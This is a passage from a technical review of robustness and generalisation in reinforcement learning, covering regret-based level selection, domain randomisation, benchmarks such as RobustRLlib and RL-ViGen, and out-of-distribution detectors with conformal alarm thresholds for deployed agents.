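These demonstrations show that policies trained in simulation can control real humanoids, but how reliably they do so is much less clear. *AGILE* (2026) reports that all five of its humanoid tasks transferred, but this is based on demonstrations because the team had no external motion-tracking system. He and Xu graded one claim from each of 185 papers on transfer in robot learning, including transfer between tasks and between robots. In 145 papers, the comparison isolated the effect of whatever was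 transferred, but only 15 of these also reported how much results varied. They found no independent replication that met their definition.

### Choosing environments by regret

A program can search for contexts in which the policy has the most to learn, instead of sampling them at random. It usually ranks them by regret, which here means how far the policy's return falls short of the best possible in that context.

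In the carpet example, driving fast has a regret of 9 on carpet and 0 on bare floors, while driving slowly has a regret of 0 on carpet and 1 on bare floors. A minimax regret policy keeps the largest regret as low as possible, so between these two it would drive slowly, no matter how rare carpet was.

Maximising the worst return would give the same answer here, but it fails if some contexts are impossible to solve. If the robot's dock is behind a locked door in one flat, every policy earns 0 there, and the worst return no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones. Regret in that flat is 0 for every policy, so the flat does not affect a choice based on worst-case regret.

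Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimax regret protects against goal misgeneralisation. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in every one, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, so its return is within ε of the best achievable under any mixture of the levels considered. If part of the level is hidden, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee weakens accordingly.

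In practice, a program has to search for high-regret levels during training. One method, robust prioritised level replay, sometimes draws new levels from the generator, estimates the policy's regret on them and stores those with the highest estimates. At other times, it trains the policy on stored levels and updates their estimates. Another method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels it has just used and stores the edited versions if their estimated regret is high.

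Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared regret-based methods with domain randomisation in a maze where a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which was nearly always in the top left corner. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so regret-based methods accumulate these levels in their store. Every regret-based method trained the mouse to find the cheese when 1% of the generated levels had it elsewhere, while domain randomisation needed about 10%.

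The weak point is the estimate. The best possible return in a level is usually unknown, so the general-purpose version substitutes the best return the agent has ever achieved there:

estimated regret = best return so far − current average return

If a level allows a return of 3 but the agent has never scored more than 1 and still averages 1, its estimated regret is 0. The level therefore appears mastered, although the true regret is 2. This probably explains why ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in the task with keys and chests. Chests were scarce in the levels that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one, so the agent seldom achieved a high return there by chance. When a graph algorithm calculated the true maximum return instead, ACCEL performed well in all three tasks, even when only 0.001% of generated levels distinguished the goals.

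Replay can't find levels that the generator never produces. ACCEL learned the right goal even when it started without these levels, but only if its edits could create them. The reward must also be correct in these unusual levels, which a designer is least likely to have checked.

### Building in what should not matter

Training in rooms with different wallpaper teaches a policy by example that wallpaper is irrelevant. A designer can also build this irrelevance into the representation φ, the network's internal summary of an observation. Two observations o₁ and o₂ can share a summary, φ(o₁) = φ(o₂), if every action earns the same expected reward after either observation and leads to the same distribution over next summaries. Pictures of the same room with different wallpaper meet both conditions.

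Kirk and colleagues connect this approach to the block MDP, in which a small set of hidden states generates a much larger set of images, and each image can come from only one state. A method from 2020 uses this structure to separate relevant from irrelevant features, and it generalises better when only the irrelevant ones change. A related system, RCAN, translates every camera image into a standard simulated style before passing it to the policy. He and Xu report that a robot arm using RCAN grasped 70% of real objects with no real training data. After training on 5,000 real grasps, the arm reached 91%, comparable to a system trained on 580,000.

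A network can also respect a symmetry. If g mirrors the scene from left to right, a mirror-symmetric policy satisfies

π(g·a | g·s) = π(a | s)

If a policy treats mirrored situations alike, a robot vacuum cleaner that has learned to pass a chair on its left can also pass one on its right. Using the same small network for every joint of a robot is another form of symmetry, and it lets one policy control bodies with different numbers of limbs.

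Either kind of structure does harm if the assumption behind it is wrong. An assumption of symmetry, for example, no longer holds for a robot with a worn left wheel. In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent could predict the reward from the right-hand wall alone, so a method that learns what to ignore could learn to ignore the coin.

### Where variation stops helping

Training across a range of conditions may help little if the range omits the real ones, and even a wide range that includes them can help less than expected. Rizvi and Tomar (2026) tested this in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, using a simulated pendulum in place of a real robot. The pendulum's true mass and length were 2.0 and 1.5, while the training simulator set both to 1.0 by default.

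| Training conditions | Average return |
|---|---|
| Default values | −771 |
| Within 50% of the defaults, which excludes the true mass | −764 |
| Anywhere from 0.3 to 3.0, which includes both true values | −749 |
| Values estimated from 10 test runs on the target | −344 |
| Values estimated from 50 test runs | −337 |

Measuring the pendulum's physical values helped far more than training on a wider range of them. Training on values within 50% of the estimates was worse than training on the estimates alone. Rizvi and Tomar explain that one policy for the whole range is mediocre on any particular pendulum, and that the wide range may have needed longer training. They used a standard algorithm that normally has no memory, so a policy that could remember enough to infer the mass might have lost less. Variation did help in one case, when the true values were even further from the defaults and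 nobody had measured them.

Very wide ranges can also stall learning. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies with fixed ranges, the widest took longest to learn, and they suspect that a hard enough task would become impossible to learn this way. Adding parameters makes it harder to cover the real conditions. If a sample has to fall within the right fifth of the range for each of ten parameters, only about one in 10 million will. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) notes that this probability shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions, so designers need good prior knowledge to choose what to sample.

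Varying a simulator's parameters does not help if the simulator lacks the relevant mechanism. The pendulum study avoided this problem because both simulators used the same equations, but real robots have friction, play in their gears and delays that no choice of mass and length can reproduce. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) varied a four-legged robot's mass, foot friction and other quantities by 5–20%, but had significant trouble on the real robot until it added a learned model of the motors. Cloth is even harder to simulate. In a 2018 experiment that He and Xu describe, a robot arm trained on randomised simulations succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest cloth task, but only about 40% on diagonal folding and 47% on hanging. Across four such studies, they conclude that randomising more heavily narrowed the gap between simulation and reality least. Transferring something other than a full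 policy, such as a single flinging movement, narrowed it more.

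## How do the robustness methods compare on the same tests?

Developers of robust training methods usually choose their own test tasks and changes, so it is hard to tell whether a method that withstands pushes on a simulated runner is better than one that withstands sensor noise on a robot arm. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes standard frameworks for such comparisons as still emerging. The broadest comparison so far is *RobustRLlib*, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026. It includes 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones. None of the six earlier libraries and benchmarks they examined had evaluated more than four robust algorithms.

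### The RobustRLlib tests

Chen and colleagues call each exact change to a task a perturbation configuration. One example is gravity at 1.2 times its normal strength for Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. There are 273 configurations in three sets:

- 220 change one thing at a time, mostly a physical quantity, at four levels of severity. The tasks cover walking, manipulation, navigation and driving, and 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms took part.
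- 44 change Hopper's observations, actions, dynamics or timing.
- 9 cover two combinations of changes and the separate parts of each combination.

The other three robust algorithms appear only in separate tests on more complex robots.

Some algorithms learned online, by acting in a simulator, and others offline, from about a million recorded steps per task. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm five times with different random seeds, froze the policies, and ran each one for 20 episodes per configuration. To compare tasks with different rewards, they converted the average return R into a score:

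S = 100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

For Hopper, R_min is −20, the return of a random policy, and R_max is 3,234, the return of an expert policy. A return of 1,607 therefore scores 50. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100.

A score of 100 means expert performance on the walking robots, the fastest physically possible performance in one maze, and the normal performance of a standard offline algorithm in a lunar landing game. Because the scale varies by task, differences between methods on one task are easier to interpret than the overall results, which average all tasks with equal weight.

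### How much did robust training help?

On average, the robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones at the mildest level of change and 5.1 points higher at the strongest. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew, so the advantage may have shrunk less as a proportion of the score than in points.

The size of the change at each of the four levels also depends on the robot. The strongest level for the walking robots raises or lowers motor strength by 40%, while a 40% change is the mildest level for a robot arm that reaches towards a target. Domain randomisation had an advantage at the mildest level on the walking robots, because its training varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10%, the same range as that level.

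A larger problem is that the 10.3 and 5.1 points combine the effect of robust training with the quality of the base algorithm. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues also compare each robust method with its own base algorithm, where a matching one exists. The table shows average gains in points, with 95% intervals.

| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the average standard algorithm |
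|---|---|---|
| Online, changes how the agent learns | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
| Online, changes the training environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
| Offline, changes how the agent learns | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Offline, changes the data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |
| Offline, generates possible futures with a learned model | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |

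The last row has the largest gain over the average standard algorithm, but all three methods in it build on IQL, a strong offline algorithm that avoids estimating values for actions outside the data. They beat IQL by only 2.5 points, so about three-quarters of their gain comes from starting with IQL.

Online methods gained more over their base algorithms than offline methods did. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fixed dataset may contain too little experience relevant to the changes, and that offline algorithms may be further limited by the caution they need to avoid overestimating values. The comparison is not entirely even, because online and offline methods faced partly different tasks and severities, and two of the offline rows each cover only one method. Among the online methods, ATLA and ATLA-SA, which train against an adversary that alters observations, trained for about 5 million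 steps, while ordinary PPO trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept these budgets because the original ATLA experiments used them, but some of the 5.5-point gain may come from longer training.

### Does a method do best against the change it targets?

In the 44 Hopper tests, the type of change a method was designed for only partly predicted where it would outperform the others. Domain randomisation built on Soft Actor-Critic was the best online method against changes in dynamics, which it targets, and against delays, which it wasn't designed for. ATLA-SA did best against errors in observations, which it targets, and against interference with actions. Its policy has a memory of the last 100 steps, which may help it detect a persistent disturbance of either kind. The best offline method depended on the type of change. A designer worried about delays would not have picked domain randomisation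 from its description, so it makes sense to test several methods on the expected change.

Chen and colleagues also tested ATLA-SA and RORL under several changes at once. RORL, the strongest offline method, discourages sharp differences in actions and values between similar states. For Hopper, they adapted a combination of changes from a humanoid robot project. Friction, mass and motor strength varied between episodes, the motors were noisy, commands arrived one or two steps late, and the robot was occasionally shoved. For Pusher, a simulated arm that pushes an object to a goal, they changed the physics, sensors and timing, and moved the goal by 25 cm.

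Both methods fell below half their normal score under the full mixtures. On Hopper, delay alone cut the score by about two-thirds. Each step lasts only 8 milliseconds, but a balancing robot that reacts late falls over. Changes in dynamics lowered the score even more. On Pusher, changes in dynamics again did the most harm, and moving the goal lowered the score by about a quarter. In both tasks, the full mixture was worse than any of its parts, so testing each part separately would have underestimated the loss.

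### A humanoid, a drawer and a battery

A policy can earn a high return and still fail in ways the reward doesn't count. Chen and colleagues trained five versions of PPO to open a drawer with a simulated Franka arm, then tested them in 14 conditions outside the reference ranges, such as a stiffer drawer or slower commands. An episode succeeded if the drawer opened more than 30 cm. They separately measured how often the arm stayed within a budget for pushing against its joint limits.

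PPO with domain randomisation and SPiDR-PPO, which trains under varied dynamics with a penalty for uncertain safety costs, both had a 99.6% success rate. SPiDR-PPO kept within the joint-limit budget in 84% of episodes, while PPO with domain randomisation did so in 0%. That version of PPO had no joint-limit constraint in training, so the gap is not evidence against domain randomisation itself. But anyone choosing by success rate alone could have picked a policy that wears out the arm.

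Chen and colleagues also simulated the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and found similar results. The two policies with the highest returns under changed physics stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of the episodes with delayed actions. These robot tests used three training runs per method rather than five, with 128 episodes per condition.

The last case is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one, called π0.5, on demonstrations of two arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse. It kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest blur, probably because blur removes the fine detail needed to line up the battery. The blur altered the images by only 13%, while a change in brightness altered them about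 seven times as much and barely affected performance, so the size of a change in the input is a poor guide to its effect.

Performance here means how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, so a policy that recovered from a mistake by taking a different route would score lower even if it inserted the battery.

### Comparison with Robust-Gymnasium and RL-ViGen

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced more than 60 tasks in which researchers can disturb an agent's observations, rewards, actions or environment. The disturbance can occur in both training and testing, or only in testing. PPO's performance fell faster when the disturbance occurred only in testing.

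Gu and colleagues tested PPO on the two-legged runner Half-Cheetah with random noise at two strengths. Wibowo and colleagues later sorted the results by the component that changed. The table shows how much each return differs from PPO's return of 5,751 without noise.

| Where the noise entered | Standard deviation 0.10 | Standard deviation 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations, in testing only | −84% | −89% |
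| Actions, in testing only | −34% | −47% |
| Rewards, in training only | +18% | +10% |

Noise in the observations did far more damage than noise in the actions, but Wibowo and colleagues warn that equal standard deviations don't mean equally strong disturbances. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 may be large for one sensor reading and trivial for another. *RobustRLlib* offers a partial remedy, which is to scale the noise to how much each reading normally varies.

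*Robust Gymnasium* tests different robust algorithms on different tasks, so its results don't rank them. Most of the algorithms also trained with the disturbance present, so the results show how well they learned under it, not how well they handle disturbances absent from training.

An older benchmark, *RL-ViGen*, covers changes in what a camera sees. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained eight algorithms in fixed scenes and tested them without further training with new colours, lighting, camera positions, layouts and robot bodies. The table shows success rates for three of the algorithms on tasks with a simulated robot hand. Wibowo and colleagues estimated the training figures from published learning curves.

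| Algorithm | In training | Colours, easy | Colours, hard | Camera, easy | Camera, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86% | 65% | 60% | 71% | 16% |
| SGQN | 89% | 62% | 32% | 73% | 51% |
| VRL3 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 61% | 22% |

PIE-G, which uses a network already trained on ordinary photographs, performed best with new colours. SGQN learns which pixels matter to a decision, and it performed best when the camera position changed by a large amount. VRL3 had the highest success rate in training but failed completely when the colours changed.

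Even two changes to the same component, such as the initial state, can have very different effects. In a driving simulator, an algorithm called SRM lost about 3% of its return under mildly different weather and 86% on new road layouts, both of which Wibowo and colleagues classify as changes in the initial state.

*RobustRLlib* and *RL-ViGen* both found that no method is best against every change, and that a method can do well on one measure but fail completely on another. All three benchmarks found large losses even from single changes. The most harmful kind of change varied, but the results don't contradict each other because the tasks and the sizes of the changes also differed. Changes in dynamics did the most harm on Hopper and Pusher, observation noise hurt PPO more than action noise on Half-Cheetah, and blur hurt the battery-inserting model more than changes in gravity did. The benchmarks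 aren't fully independent, because Gu and Shi worked on both *Robust Gymnasium* and *RobustRLlib*.

### What the benchmarks miss

A benchmark's main result depends on which changes its designers choose to test. All 220 configurations behind the 10.3-point and 5.1-point advantages change the dynamics, if we follow Wibowo and colleagues in classifying interference with an action after the policy has chosen it as a change in dynamics. The two figures therefore don't measure how much robust training helps against a faulty sensor.

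Testing a fixed list of changes also doesn't show what an attacker could find. Gu and colleagues let a language model choose false observations for PPO within set limits, and this reduced performance more than random noise from the same range did. An adversary trained against the policy might do even more damage.

A score can also fall either because the policy handles the change poorly or because the task became harder. Some of the Pusher tests make the arm's parts up to 32 times as heavy, and one maze test cuts motor strength to 5%. Perhaps no policy could do well under those conditions. Training a separate policy for each changed condition would give an estimate of the achievable score, as the matched defenders do in the MiniCAGE experiments, but it would multiply the work of testing.

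Almost all of this evidence comes from simulation, and Yuan and colleagues list the lack of real-world tests as a limitation. For the battery task, Chen and colleagues used logs from a real robot to check two of their settings. The measured delay of 83 milliseconds and the noise in the commands both matched the second of the four severity levels, so the tests covered milder and harsher conditions than the real ones. Most of the other severity levels have no such check.

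Averages also hide differences between tasks. In *RobustRLlib*, algorithms that reuse old experience generally did better on the walking robots, while those that learn only from recent experience did better in a maze and a car race. An average over conditions can also hide complete failure in a few, as with the vacuum cleaner that drove fast and got stuck on carpet. Gu and colleagues mention alternatives, such as the worst result or the average over the worst few, but they mostly report ordinary performance.

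### What a robustness claim must state

Wibowo and colleagues argue that a robustness claim should name the component that changed, when it changed, and the exact changes tested, and should cover only those. Chen and colleagues describe each change by its source, the quantity affected, how the change works, its size, how often it takes a new value, any schedule, and the random seed. The problems in the comparisons above suggest further items to report. The table's example uses one of the Hopper tests.

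| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Component and timing | Transition dynamics, changed between training and testing |
| The change and its size | A push of 60 newtons on the robot's torso |
| Its pattern over time | About 0.1 seconds long, every 2 seconds, in a random direction |
| What the agent experienced beforehand | No pushes in training |
| Whether it kept learning | No, the policy was frozen |
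| Points of comparison | The same policy without pushes, and the base algorithm with them, after equal training |
| Measures of success | Average and worst return, and any safety limits |
| Amount of evidence | Five training runs, 20 episodes each, with the spread between runs |

A policy can lose a smaller percentage of its return than another and still perform worse. In the hardest weather in the *RL-ViGen* driving tests, the DrQ algorithm lost 40% of its return and SRM lost 51%, but SRM's return was still almost twice DrQ's.

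The claim "PPO is robust to noise" meets none of these requirements. On Half-Cheetah, PPO trained without noise kept 66% of its return with noise of standard deviation 0.10 in its actions, and 16% with the same amount in its observations.

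## Can a deployed agent detect that conditions have changed?

In all three robustness benchmarks, well-trained policies lost much of their performance after some single changes, so an operator needs to know when a deployed agent is in conditions it can't handle. The policy's output doesn't indicate this, because its network produces action probabilities on thick carpet just as it does on a bare floor. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a separate monitor that scores how much current observations or transitions differ from those in training and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

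### Ordinary pictures, abnormal movements

A detector for an image classifier can judge each picture separately, because the classifier does not influence which picture comes next. But a robot vacuum cleaner's next picture depends on where it has just driven. Suppose the owner lays a thick carpet, and a command that used to move the robot 10 cm now moves it 6 cm. Each picture still shows an ordinary view of the flat, and only the combination of one view, the command and the next view is abnormal.

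Conversely, a jammed wheel may carry the robot into a corner it never visited in training, so that its pictures become unusual although the camera and the flat are unchanged. Successive pictures also resemble each other, so a thousand frames of the same corner hold far less information than a thousand independent ones. A statistical test that assumes independent samples will therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is.

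### Scoring a single step

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, set out the formulas of several common detectors. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a set of readings x lies from the normal average, allowing for how the readings usually vary together:

z = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

μ is the average of the normal readings, Σ is their covariance matrix, and λI is a small term that keeps the matrix inversion stable. Suppose the robot's readings include motor power and speed, each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above average, the score is about 1. If power is one standard deviation above average and speed is one below, the score is 20, although neither reading is unusual on its own. The high score would reveal the carpet, but only because the readings include speed.

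A more direct method is to predict the next state and measure the error. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, trains several networks on normal transitions. Each network outputs a probability distribution over next states, given the current state and action. The detector draws K samples from each of the M networks and takes the smallest squared error:

z = min over m, k of ‖s′ − ŝ(m, k)‖²

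Taking the minimum allows for randomness in the environment. If the robot sometimes slips on a tiled floor, some samples should include a slip, so a real slip gets a low score.

Ensemble disagreement also uses several networks, but ignores what actually happened:

z = (1/M) Σ ‖ŝ(m) − s̄‖²

where ŝ(m) is network m's prediction and s̄ is the average prediction. The networks tend to disagree in situations that were rare in training. On the new carpet, however, they may all predict a movement of 10 cm. Their disagreement is then 0, while the squared prediction error is 16 cm², so this detector can miss a change in a familiar place.

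### Adding up evidence

A small change may never produce an extreme score at any one step. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up moderate excesses, much like the running scores that MBCD uses to detect a new context:

g(t) = max(0, g(t − 1) + e(t) − ν − k)

Here e(t) is the latest error, ν is its normal average, and k is a slack term that keeps small fluctuations from adding up. Suppose ν is 1, k is 0.5, the alarm threshold is 3, and the carpet begins at step 5.

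| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Cumulative sum | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

The alarm comes at step 9, the fifth step on carpet. The largest error, 2.4, occurs on the bare floor, so a threshold on single errors set high enough to ignore it would also miss the carpet.

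Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that real faults often leave a pattern over time. A smudge on a lens, for example, causes similar errors in picture after picture. Their detector, DEXTER, looks for such patterns in three steps:

1. Take the last 10 values of each reading and calculate a large set of statistics, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values.
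2. Pass the statistics for each reading to an isolation forest, a collection of random decision trees trained on normal data. The trees split the data at random values, and an unusual case tends to end up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score.
3. Average the scores over all the readings.

A variant, DEXTER+C, feeds these averages into a cumulative sum.

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replace DEXTER's 794 statistics per reading with two. One is the average of the window. The other measures how closely the latest value matches the earlier ones:

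k = s × exp(−d/σ²), where d = Σ (latest value − earlier value)²

The constants s and σ set the scale. If all the values are the same, d is 0 and k equals s. A sudden jump in the latest value brings k close to 0. The average can reveal a lasting shift in a reading, and the second statistic can reveal a change in its short-term pattern. Training takes about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER.

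Nasvytis and colleagues tested detectors on noise that became correlated over time partway through an episode, without changing in strength. They also tested them on changes in how actions affected the environment. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Reacher is a simulated arm that moves towards a target.

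| Change | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole: each sensor error resembles the last | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Reacher: each sensor error resembles the one two steps before | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Reacher: severe noise in the actions | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

In the first two rows, which use medium-strength noise, the detectors that examine a window of readings did better, while PEDM did far better when the actions went badly wrong. Aljaafari and colleagues write that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests with correlated sensor noise, but in one of them, a Reacher test, their results show PEDM scoring 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

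### Nine faults on a lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench*, which Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, compares eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent fires engines to land a small craft. The agent receives eight readings, such as position, speed and tilt, and chooses among four actions. Mittag and colleagues fitted each detector to 30 normal episodes, then tested it on nine faults, with 20 episodes per fault. Episodes lasted 500 steps, and the fault began a third of the way through.

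The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault, and how long it took to raise an alarm. An episode without an alarm counts as 334 steps, the time from the start of the fault to the end of the episode. "Time-series features" is a simpler method related to DEXTER. "Density" gives a high score to states far from most normal ones.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Average delay (steps) |
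|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| All readings shift and spread out | Density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Engines repeat an old command | Density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Every movement is larger | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
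| Movements gradually become larger | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Movements are larger only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

Noise, missing readings and shuffled readings were almost perfectly detectable. Late readings were much harder to detect, because each one is a real reading from a few steps earlier and looks normal by itself. The last fault occurs only when the main engine fires, and even PEDM, which takes the action into account, detected it little better than chance.

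PEDM had the highest average AUROC over all nine faults, at 0.874, followed by time-series features at 0.839. But PEDM took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, against 49 for time-series features. Its alarm threshold was the highest score in a set of normal data, so a faulty step could easily outscore a normal one without triggering an alarm. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks cases, and an operator also has to choose a threshold. With a threshold low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps, PEDM would also flag 38% of normal steps.

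The size of a fault affects detection as much as its kind. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when every movement was 15% larger than normal, and 0.927 when movements were 2.2 times normal size.

These results come from one task and one trained policy. Mittag and colleagues added the sensor faults to recordings of normal flights, so the agent never acted on the false readings. A deployed agent would respond to them and fly differently, which might make the faults easier or harder to detect.

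### A detector that tracked the time

Comparing a detector's scores before and after a fault begins can overstate how well it detects faults. A lander's behaviour changes as it descends, so scores can drift even when nothing is wrong. A detector that outputs only the number of steps since the episode began would get a perfect AUROC of 1, because every score after the fault is higher than every score before it.

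Mittag and colleagues therefore compare scores at matched time steps, such as step 300 of a faulty episode and step 300 of a normal episode with the same random seed. The step counter gives the same value in both, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

One of the eight detectors, which estimates how quickly similar trajectories drift apart (Lyapunov divergence), worked much like the step counter. Its average AUROC was 0.901 in the before-and-after comparison and 0.539 with matched steps. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of entirely normal episodes as "faulty", it still scored 0.812.

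Other detectors have the same problem. In a follow-up paper, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, the same team (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested 15 detectors on six tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each, and eight of the detectors appeared to find faults in normal episodes. The paper also introduces a detector called ACTI. One network predicts the next state from the current one, another does the reverse, and the score depends on how unusual the difference between their results is for that time step.

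ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.905 for DEXTER. These averages cover only the four faults that could be set up consistently in every task, so they aren't comparable with July's. The backward network, which had motivated the method, added nothing. Mittag and colleagues recommend a version without it, which had a similar AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner. Much of the gain came from averaging scores over 20 steps and adjusting for their normal level at each time step. Taking the action into account raised the AUROC by only 0.01, probably because these policies nearly always choose the same action in a given state, so the action adds little information.

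Adjusting for the time step requires episodes with a common starting point, as a vacuum cleaner's runs have. A network defender that operates for months has no such point, so its operator would need another basis for comparison, such as the hour of the day.

### How often will it raise a false alarm?

A false-alarm rate of 1% per step produces an average of five false alarms in a normal 500-step episode. If false alarms occurred independently, 99.3% of normal episodes would contain at least one. In practice they tend to cluster, so more episodes have none, but the average is still five. Most detectors in the November tests had thresholds that flagged about 5% of normal steps, or 25 per 500.

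Limiting false alarms to 1% of episodes would require a rate of about 1 in 50,000 steps, again assuming independence. Checking such a low rate takes a lot of normal data, since even 100 episodes would produce only one false alarm on average. Setting the threshold for whole episodes is simpler. DEXTER+C records the highest cumulative sum in each of a set of normal episodes and sets the threshold so that only 1% of these maxima exceed it.

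Even an accurate detector may raise mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose one episode in 1,000 has a fault, and the detector catches 95% of faulty episodes but also flags 1% of normal ones. Over 1,000 episodes, it would raise about one correct alarm and ten false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

### What conformal guarantees assume

Conformal methods set a threshold by ranking scores and can limit false alarms without assuming any particular distribution. Suppose a detector has scored 99 normal episodes and raises an alarm only if a new episode scores higher than all of them. If the new episode is also normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%.

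This argument requires the episodes to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely. Separate cleaning runs under unchanged conditions may come close to this, but steps within a run do not, because each depends on the one before. The guarantee also does not cover how many real changes the detector catches, which depends on the changes.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) claim to guarantee a detection rate in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. They train five networks to reconstruct the next state from the previous state and a compressed version of the next state, and record the errors in the training environment. The detector raises an alarm only when all five errors exceed a threshold. To guarantee a detection rate of 95%, their algorithm sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of the recorded errors.

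But those errors come only from the training environment, so we can't use them to predict how large the errors will be after a change. For a single network, the 95% rate follows only if abnormal transitions produce errors at least as large as normal ones, and about 95% of normal transitions would also exceed the threshold. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms, so they require all five networks to agree. This must also reduce how many real changes they detect. Their detector ranked cases well on altered versions of LunarLander, with an AUROC of 0.762, compared with 0.657 for DEXTER and 0.648 for PEDM. But AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so this result doesn't test the guarantee.

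For continuous monitoring, a conformal martingale accumulates evidence in the form of a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. Each new score gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of normal scores at least as high. The detector starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it at each observation by a factor such as

1 / (2√p)

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, and a p-value of 0.81 reduces it by almost half. As long as conditions stay the same, the average factor is 1, so the stake has no tendency to grow. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise it from 1 to 125. As *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains, an alarm threshold of 100 limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%, however long monitoring lasts.

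This keeps false alarms from adding up over 500 steps, but it still requires exchangeable data. An operator could update the stake once per cleaning run instead of once per step, though an alarm would then take several runs. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) analyses a method whose detection time is close to log N / D, where N sets the range of times at which the change may occur and D is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old. Smaller changes therefore take longer to detect, and halving D roughly doubles the detection time.

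### What can follow an alarm?

An alarm is useful only if it triggers a response. The system can switch to a fallback controller that is simpler and more cautious than the policy. For a self-driving car, the fallback might be to park at the roadside. The fallback also has to work under the new conditions. A robot vacuum that responds to an alarm by driving back to its dock may get stuck on the carpet that caused the alarm, so stopping where it is may be safer.

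The agent can also ask for help while it continues with low-risk actions, or hand over control to a person. Handover takes time, and an intruder can do a lot of damage while an analyst works out what has happened. Some systems could adapt instead, using the methods for changing environments described earlier. Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms can cause needless shutdowns and teach operators to ignore alerts.

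Whether to act on an alarm depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 9% of alarms are real, there are about 10.5 false alarms for every real one, so an automatic response is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 10.5 times as much harm in a real case as it causes in a false one. In MiniCAGE, the agent loses 1 point for restoring a machine and 10 points for each disruption of the critical server. Restoring after every alarm would be worthwhile if each restore after a real alarm prevented two disruptions, but not if it prevented only one.

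### The Vanderbilt monitor for network defenders

Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, built a monitor at Vanderbilt University for a defender in CAGE 2. The defender combines learned policies with a behaviour tree, a fixed hierarchy of checks and actions. The monitor works as follows:

1. Run the defender against one attacker for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, and record every state, action and next state. This takes about 27 hours per attacker.
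2. Store how often each transition occurred. The monitor uses a "probabilistic neural network" for this, which works much like a lookup table.
3. In operation, look up each new transition. If its recorded probability is not above a threshold, raise an alarm.
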